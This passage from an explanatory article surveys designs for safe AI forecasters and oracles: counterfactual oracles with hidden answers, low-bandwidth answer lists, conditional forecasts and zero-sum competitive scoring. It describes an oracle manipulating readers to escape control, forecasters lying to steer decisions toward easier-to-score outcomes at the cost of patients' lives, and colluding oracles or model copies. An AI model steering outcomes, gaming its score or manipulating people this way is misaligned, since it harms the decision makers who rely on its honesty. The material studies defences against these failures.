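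Scoring forecasts against the election result can correct this kind of influence. If the October forecast copies a mistake from September's, it scores worse, and training can teach the model to stop copying. But if the August forecast changed how people voted and so helped cause the result it predicted, the final score rewards the October forecast for predicting that same result.

### Would it help to keep the forecasts private?

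Developers could avoid influence during training by using long questions that have already resolved, such as elections held after a model's training data end. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that one question can leak the answer to another. A model that learns who won an election also learns something about who won the primaries. Training on questions in date order still doesn't properly simulate forecasting further into the future.

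For a live chain, privacy protects the scores only as far as it stops both people and later versions of the model from seeing the forecasts:

| Who sees the forecasts before the election | What the August forecast can influence | Use before the election |
|---|---|---|
| The public sees all of them | Voters and later forecasts | People can respond from August on |
| The public sees only the August forecast | Voters, and later forecasts that take their response into account | People can respond, but get no updates |
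| Only officials preparing for the vote see them | Little, if the officials only prepare and nothing leaks | Protective |
| Nobody sees them, including the later model | Nothing | None |

Hiding only the intermediate forecasts would keep them from adding to the influence of the first one, but the September forecast would still reflect what people did after reading the August forecast. Starting a fresh copy of the model each month would make it rely less on old answers, but if it could search the news, it might find the published August forecast there.

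Limiting access to a forecast works best when people use it to prepare for an outcome rather than change it. An election office could use a private forecast of a close race to hire staff for a recount, which would not change who won. A campaign that wanted to change the result would need the August forecast while there was still time to act on it. The AI companies wanted a shared forecast to help them coordinate, so they could not keep it private from one another.

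## Can influence be cut by hiding answers or making forecasts conditional?

Keeping a forecast secret stops it from influencing the outcome it is scored on, but then nobody can act on it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) suggested hiding a few randomly chosen answers, grading the oracle only on those, and letting people read the rest. A forecaster can also publish a conditional forecast, which gives a separate prediction for each way people might respond. Neither design depends on a short scoring window.

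### Grading only the answers nobody reads

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's worst case, the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it would get the highest possible reward by escaping human control, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. They first consider an oracle whose operators never reward it and always switch it off before anyone reads its answer. This oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers or by being accurate, so it is safe but useless.

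Their counterfactual oracle adds an occasional reward:

1. Someone asks a question that an automatic system will later be able to check, such as what a company's profit will be.
2. The oracle answers without knowing whether anyone will read the answer.
3. A random draw decides whether to hide it. Suppose this happens to one answer in 20.
4. If the answer is not hidden, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero and then read the answer.
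5. If the answer is hidden, nobody ever reads it. The automatic system waits for the result and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule.

The oracle's expected reward is therefore

chance that the answer is hidden × expected score when nobody reads it.

The answer can't change the random draw, and a hidden answer can't change the outcome, so the oracle gets the best expected reward by reporting its best estimate of what will happen if nobody reads its answer. This holds however rarely the operators hide answers, because a smaller chance of hiding reduces the expected reward for every answer in the same proportion. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two parallel worlds. The answer affects the actual world, but the reward depends only on the other world, where nobody reads the answer.

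The scoring window can stay open for years, since nobody responds to the answers that count.

### Six, 7.8 or 10.5?

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, each company earned a fixed profit, ranging from 0 to 25. If people read it, investors and customers responded, and the company earned 70 percent of that fixed profit plus 60 percent of the forecast.

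Take a company that earns 6 when nobody reads the forecast. The oracle learns to forecast 6. When people read that forecast, the profit is

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

A forecast of 7.8 would also be too low, since it would lead to a profit of about 8.9. The fixed point is the forecast *x* that satisfies

*x* = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6*x*,

which is 10.5.

The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the forecasts people read. When people read a forecast, profits would be 30 percent higher than predicted, so even a perfectly trained oracle would underestimate them. The company earns 1.8 more with the forecast than it would have without it. Hiding answers, like scoring forecasts before people adapt, therefore removes the incentive to steer profits but doesn't stop the forecasts from influencing them.

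Whether the unread figure is useful depends on what people want to do with it. In the ward example, a counterfactual oracle would report the 20 percent risk that applies if staff don't see the alert. Staff need this number to decide whether to treat the patient, even though treatment then lowers the risk to 12 percent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to prevent themselves from coming true.

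Someone who has to cope with the actual outcome needs a different number from the one a counterfactual oracle gives. In the concert example, if no driver would think of the country road without the app, the oracle would forecast a 10-minute drive on that road, and showing drivers that forecast leads to a 50-minute drive.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the premise of such an answer becomes false as soon as someone reads it. He accepts that the answer will have influence, since people consult an oracle in order to be influenced, but he worries that when a question has several fixed points, an oracle that chooses among them is deciding what happens. He proposes that the oracle instead report a range, set by a rule that leaves it no choice. In simple cases, the range runs from the outcome with no information to the fixed point that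 people would reach by repeatedly correcting the forecast. If people respond to a range no more strongly than to the figures within it, the company's investors would be told 6 to 10.5, which is true but vague.

### The price of a hidden answer

Hiding answers can harm the people they would have helped. Suppose the ward's system raises 1,000 alerts and the hospital hides one in 20. Staff never see 50 of the alerts, and since treatment lowers the risk by 8 percentage points, about 4 more patients deteriorate. The hospital gets 50 results that treatment did not affect, which is only enough for a rough check of the forecasts. If the true risk is 20 percent, the share of these patients who deteriorate could easily be anywhere from 9 to 31 percent. Comparing them with the patients whose alerts staff saw would also give the hospital an estimate of the alert's influence, as a randomized trial would.

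Hiding answers has a much greater drawback when questions are rare. If people consulted an oracle once before every American presidential election and hid one answer in 20, it would be graded about once every 80 years. Developers could train it on past elections first, but they would then be relying mostly on that training.

A counterfactual oracle learns what happens when people don't know its forecast, so it can learn about an action only if people sometimes take that action without the forecast's advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle can learn to answer this only if someone tries the treatment even when its answer is hidden.

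*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which people read every answer, but the oracle plans each one using a model of the world in which its answer is sometimes erased. This saves the 4 patients, but the hospital loses the 50 results that would have shown whether the model was accurate for untreated patients.

Hiding answers at random has an advantage over training on past events. A predictor trained only on old questions might notice that a new question is about an event that hasn't happened yet and begin to steer the outcome. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post on an AI safety forum, explains that under random hiding, any answer might be the one that is hidden and graded. The oracle can't be honest only when it is graded, because it doesn't know when that will be. But an oracle that cared about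 later scores, or about something else, could still use the answers people read to pursue that aim.

Yoshua Bengio's research organization, LawZero, is working on a predictor that would remove the incentive to influence outcomes without hiding answers at random. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that learns only from a fixed set of data, so the effects of its answers never feed back into its training. A separate guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the harm that releasing an answer might do. If releasing it looks too much more dangerous than withholding it, the system gives no prediction, which reduces influence directly. Bengio and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor of the kind they consider. The proof doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes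 or from people who misuse honest predictions.

### When another oracle answers instead

Hiding an oracle's answer keeps forecasts from influencing the outcome only if no other forecast takes its place. Suppose that whenever the company forecast is hidden, its users ask a second oracle and publish its answer. The second oracle forecasts 6, the profit if its own answer is hidden too. People usually read that answer, so the profit is usually 7.8. A first oracle that can predict this will forecast about 7.7 instead of 6, allowing for the one time in 20 when the second answer is also hidden. With two spare oracles, the first one's best forecast would be about 8.8, and with more it would approach the fixed point of 10.5. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that nobody should ask the same question again after an answer is hidden.

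A single hospital could enforce that rule, but competing companies probably couldn't. A commenter on the forum post about counterfactual oracles imagines several groups independently building them to predict the same market. Suppose there are five groups and each hides one answer in 20 at random. When one group's answer is hidden, the chance that the other four are hidden too is one in 160,000. Each oracle would therefore learn almost entirely from outcomes that the other oracles had influenced. The groups could solve this by using the same random draw, but then they would all have to hide their answers to the same questions, even when one of them could profit from using its answer.

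*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) applies the idea to models that predict what would be observed under given conditions, as a language model might. Users would ask such a model to predict a world in which a random number generator had told everyone to ignore the model's output. According to the paper, this should largely keep the model from taking its own influence into account. But the imagined world might contain other AI systems whose predictions people do read, so the paper recommends asking about worlds with no powerful AI systems. The more AI systems influence ordinary events, the less such a world will resemble the one users live in.

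### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. It might name the stock that will do best next week, for example, but it couldn't add a persuasive paragraph. The list limits how much harm an answer can do. But people always read the answer, so the oracle can still make its choice come true by naming it, and it still has an incentive to steer the outcome. It is best suited to questions where hearing the answer doesn't change which answer is right.

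Using several such oracles can defeat the limit on message length. Suppose designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 different answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't grade the first half before asking for the second, the two halves might together form a dangerous message that neither oracle could have sent alone.

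### A separate forecast for each response

Conditional forecasts let people read every answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, shows how they resolve the "prophet's dilemma" of Covid-19. In that example, officials impose social distancing only if the forecast is for many cases, so any single forecast proves wrong.

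Suppose the forecaster instead correctly predicts many cases without distancing and few with it. Officials impose distancing, few cases follow, and the forecast is correct. It would also have been correct if they had decided against distancing. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly predicts global temperatures under several scenarios for future air pollution.

The forecast still has a great deal of influence, because it persuaded officials to act, but it doesn't change whether either of its statements is true. That is the case only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the responses it lists. Boeken and colleagues proved that if researchers know only which things can affect which others, and not how, they can be sure a correct conditional forecast exists only if its influence is limited in this way.

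In practice, making a forecast conditional can easily fail to remove its influence. If frightened residents stay home after reading the forecast, whatever officials decide, then the number of cases without official distancing measures also depends on the forecast. The forecaster would have to make the forecast conditional on residents' behavior too. Hudson gives the example of a diner choosing where to have lunch. Even with a separate forecast for each restaurant, she still has to choose what to order, and a prediction that she won't enjoy the meal might lead her to choose something cheap.

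A more detailed list leaves less room for influence of this kind but quickly grows long. If officials decide each month for six months whether to impose distancing, there are 64 possible sequences of decisions. Hudson proved that, with his scoring method, a decision maker can find the best option by repeatedly splitting the list in half and asking for forecasts about each half. A list of 1,000 detailed plans would take about 10 comparisons.

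### How a forecaster can profit from a lie

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, an ordinary scoring rule may not reward it. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that must decide which patients receive extra care. For one type of patient, the risk of death is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. An honest forecaster reports both figures, the unit provides the care, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

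Suppose the forecaster instead reports a 90 percent risk without extra care and 95 percent with it. The care now appears harmful, so the unit withholds it. The 90 percent forecast is correct, and its expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. For every 100 such patients, 70 more die, yet the forecaster gets a better score. Nobody discovers that the 95 percent figure was a lie, because no patient received the extra care.

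The same thing can happen when no lives are at stake. Boeken and colleagues imagine a forecaster who finds traffic on a highway hard to predict. The forecaster falsely predicts a terrible jam there, so everyone takes a road where traffic is easier to predict, and the forecaster is graded only on that road.

The forecast for the chosen response is accurate in these examples, but Boeken and colleagues show that it can be inaccurate too. In one of their examples, an event has a 50 percent chance under the first response and a 25 percent chance under the second. The decision maker chooses the second only if its forecast is at least 40 percent and the forecast for the first is at most 40 percent. Reporting the true chances leads to the first response and an expected penalty of 0.25. Reporting 40 percent for both leads to the second response and an expected penalty of 0.21, although the forecast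 for it is 15 points too high. If the decision maker chooses at random a third of the time, the false report still has the lower expected penalty, about 0.22 compared with 0.24 for the true one.

They generalized from cases like this and proved that if some outcomes are easier to predict than others, no ordinary scoring rule can make the correct conditional forecast the best one for every way people might use it. This is true even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the listed responses.

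### Paying for results or for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues offer two repairs. One pays the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision maker, plus a small bonus for accuracy. In the intensive care example, let a patient's survival be worth 1 point and an accurate forecast up to 0.5 points:

| Forecast risk without care | Forecast risk with care | What the unit does | Points for survival | Points for accuracy | Total |
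|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% (honest) | Gives care | 0.80 | 0.420 | 1.220 |
| 90% | 30% | Gives care | 0.80 | 0.415 | 1.215 |
| 90% | 95% | Withholds care | 0.10 | 0.455 | 0.555 |

A forecaster that lied to get an easier question would now lose far more than it gained. The accuracy bonus is still needed, because without it a forecast of 30 percent would score as well as the honest one. The bonus must be smaller than the 0.7-point difference here between the best response and any other, or the forecaster might give up a good outcome for a more predictable one.

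This repair gives the forecaster a stake in the result instead of trying to make it indifferent, and relies on the decision maker to describe a good result correctly. Survival is a reasonable measure for one patient, but it is much harder to write down everything that matters in an epidemic or a race between AI companies. Hudson also warns that the approach can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or how she reports it. If a powerful predictor is rewarded for satisfying users, it might be easier for it to change what they want than to change the world to suit them.

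The other repair is to grade only the error part of the Brier penalty, as described earlier. For a conditional forecast, the grader groups cases by the response people chose and compares the forecast for that response with the results. This works even if the forecast affects the outcome in other ways, as long as some forecast would be correct for the responses people choose. The grader needs at least two cases of every response that occurs.

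In the intensive care example, the honest forecaster now has an expected penalty of zero. So does the forecaster who lies about extra care, because the forecast for untreated patients is also correct. Lying no longer reduces the expected penalty, but it doesn't increase it either, so a forecaster with any other reason to prefer that patients go untreated could still lie.

To make the lie costly, someone has to try the other response. In a method that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011, the decision maker gives every option some chance and divides each score by the chance of the option that was chosen. If the unit did the opposite of what it thought best for one patient in 20, penalties in those cases would count 20 times over. The total expected penalty would then be 0.25 for the honest forecaster and 0.81 for the liar. But for every 100 patients, the unit would deny care to 5 people it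 knew how to help, and three or four of them would die as a result. (Hiding answers has a similar cost, since it also requires some decisions to ignore what the forecaster knows.)

### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution keeps the decision maker's choice free and adds a second forecaster. Each one's score is

own accuracy score − average accuracy score of the others.

The two forecasters' scores always add up to zero. If both make the same prediction, each gets zero whether the question was easy or hard, so neither gains by steering the unit toward patients whose outcomes are easier to predict.

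Suppose forecaster A is honest, while B reports that the risk would be 95 percent if the unit provided extra care. Hudson's decision maker considers only the most favorable forecast for each option, so the unit acts on A's forecast of 20 percent and provides the care. A's expected penalty is 0.16 and B's is about 0.72, so A gains 0.56 points and B loses the same amount.

If both told B's lie, the unit would withhold care and both would score zero. But either could then gain 0.56 points by switching to the truth. If B told the opposite lie, that the risk without care is only 10 percent, the unit would withhold care, most of the patients would die, and B would lose 0.64 points to A.

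Hudson's main theorem generalizes this. If two or more forecasters all know the true probabilities, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that none of them can gain by changing only their own report. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the option she would choose if she knew the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that option are honest. With exactly two forecasters, she can average their forecasts instead of using the more favorable one if her preferences meet a standard consistency condition. Hudson also proved that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Unlike paying for results, these rules don't require the decision maker to say in advance which outcomes are good.

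The assumption that all the forecasters know the same things matters because a weak competitor brings back the incentive to steer. Suppose B knows nothing and says 50 percent for every question, and the unit averages the two forecasts. B's penalty is always 0.25. If A is honest, the unit gives the care and A expects to gain 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 points. If A claims that the risk with care is 95 percent, the averages are 72.5 percent with care and 70 percent without, so the unit withholds the care and A expects to gain 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 points.

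Two copies of one model would have the same knowledge, but they might also behave alike. If both told the same lie, neither would lose points to the other. By the theorem, each could raise its score by giving a different answer. This incentive should be enough to prevent the shared lie if each copy tries to maximize its own score and treats the other's answer as fixed. It gives less protection if the copies share another goal and are willing to give up points for it.

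### Do competing models learn to be honest?

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker used the forecasts to choose actions, usually favoring those with better expected results. The training calculation included each forecast's effect on the decision maker's choice, so that an ordinary predictor could learn to steer that choice.

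Networks trained on their own scores became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker chose. But after an early improvement, their accuracy across all eight actions fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. The worse a network's forecast for an action became, the more its score benefited from steering the decision maker away from that action.

As networks trained in competition, both measures of their accuracy kept improving, and so did the decision maker's results. In one version, each network competed with an exact copy of itself. In another, the researcher randomly switched off different parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts, and the method worked about as well. This suggests that the method still works when forecasters disagree slightly, though these disagreements were much smaller than those between an expert and a forecaster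 who knows nothing.

Another experiment started with networks that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different forecasts removed this behavior faster and more completely than training that leaves out the forecast's effect on decisions, such as training on historical data. Competition with an exact copy did no better than that kind of training. Hudson suggests that small differences help because the more accurate forecaster gains when the decision maker chooses the action on which the two forecasters disagree.

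The experiments used small networks with known probabilities and a complete list of actions. They show that the incentive works as the theorem predicts in that setting. They do not show whether large language models would respond to it the same way, or what would happen if those models influenced people through something other than the listed actions.

### The responses nobody tries

If officials impose social distancing, nobody finds out how many cases there would have been without it. So a forecaster who always predicted disaster without distancing could avoid ever being proved wrong, as long as officials always imposed it.

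Competition helps only a little here. A forecaster normally loses nothing by lying about an option that nobody chooses. A rival could punish an extreme lie by making that option look attractive enough that the decision maker chooses it, and then being more accurate about the result. But the rival would have to exaggerate too, which would lower its own score. In the intensive care example, no lie is extreme enough for this to work under the Brier score. As long as A keeps recommending the care, B could report any risk above 20 percent for patients without it.

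The unit would still make the right choice for each patient. But if two patients needed its last bed, it would have to know how much the care would help each of them, and that requires an honest forecast for the patient it turns away.

Hudson found two ways to encourage honesty about other options. A decision maker who is willing to choose partly at random can get honest forecasts for every option she might pick, and she can exclude any she considers unacceptable. Choosing at random would work for two similar treatments, but not for withholding lifesaving care. Alternatively, if the forecasters disagree about any option, she could always choose one on which they disagree. In theory that makes them honest about everything, but even a tiny error by one forecaster could then lead her to choose a terrible option.

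The hospital can get some of the missing evidence by occasionally hiding an alert. It then learns what happens when patients whom staff would have treated go untreated, a part of the conditional forecast it normally can't check. It could do this for mild conditions, where a missed alert does little harm, and use the results to judge whether to trust the forecaster about severe ones. But a forecaster who knew which cases were mild could be honest only about those.

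A short horizon makes both designs easier to run because results arrive sooner and people have less time to ask another oracle or respond in ways that aren't on the list. Neither requires a horizon shorter than the response delay, so a 12-hour ward alert can still help staff prevent the outcome.

| Design | What it removes | What people can still use it for | How a short horizon helps |
|---|---|---|---|
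| Counterfactual oracle | The incentive to steer, if no other forecast replaces the hidden one | Deciding whether to prevent an outcome; less useful for coping with it | More graded results, and less time for another oracle to interfere |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Neither, but it limits what an answer can do | Choosing from a short list | Designers can grade each answer before asking the next question |
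| Conditional forecast with an ordinary score | Influence on each separate forecast, but not on which response people choose | Comparing responses, if the forecaster is honest | Fewer possible responses to list |
| Conditional forecasts from competing predictors | The same influence, and the incentive to steer if the predictors are equally well informed | Choosing the best response | Fewer possible responses to list, and faster feedback on the chosen one |
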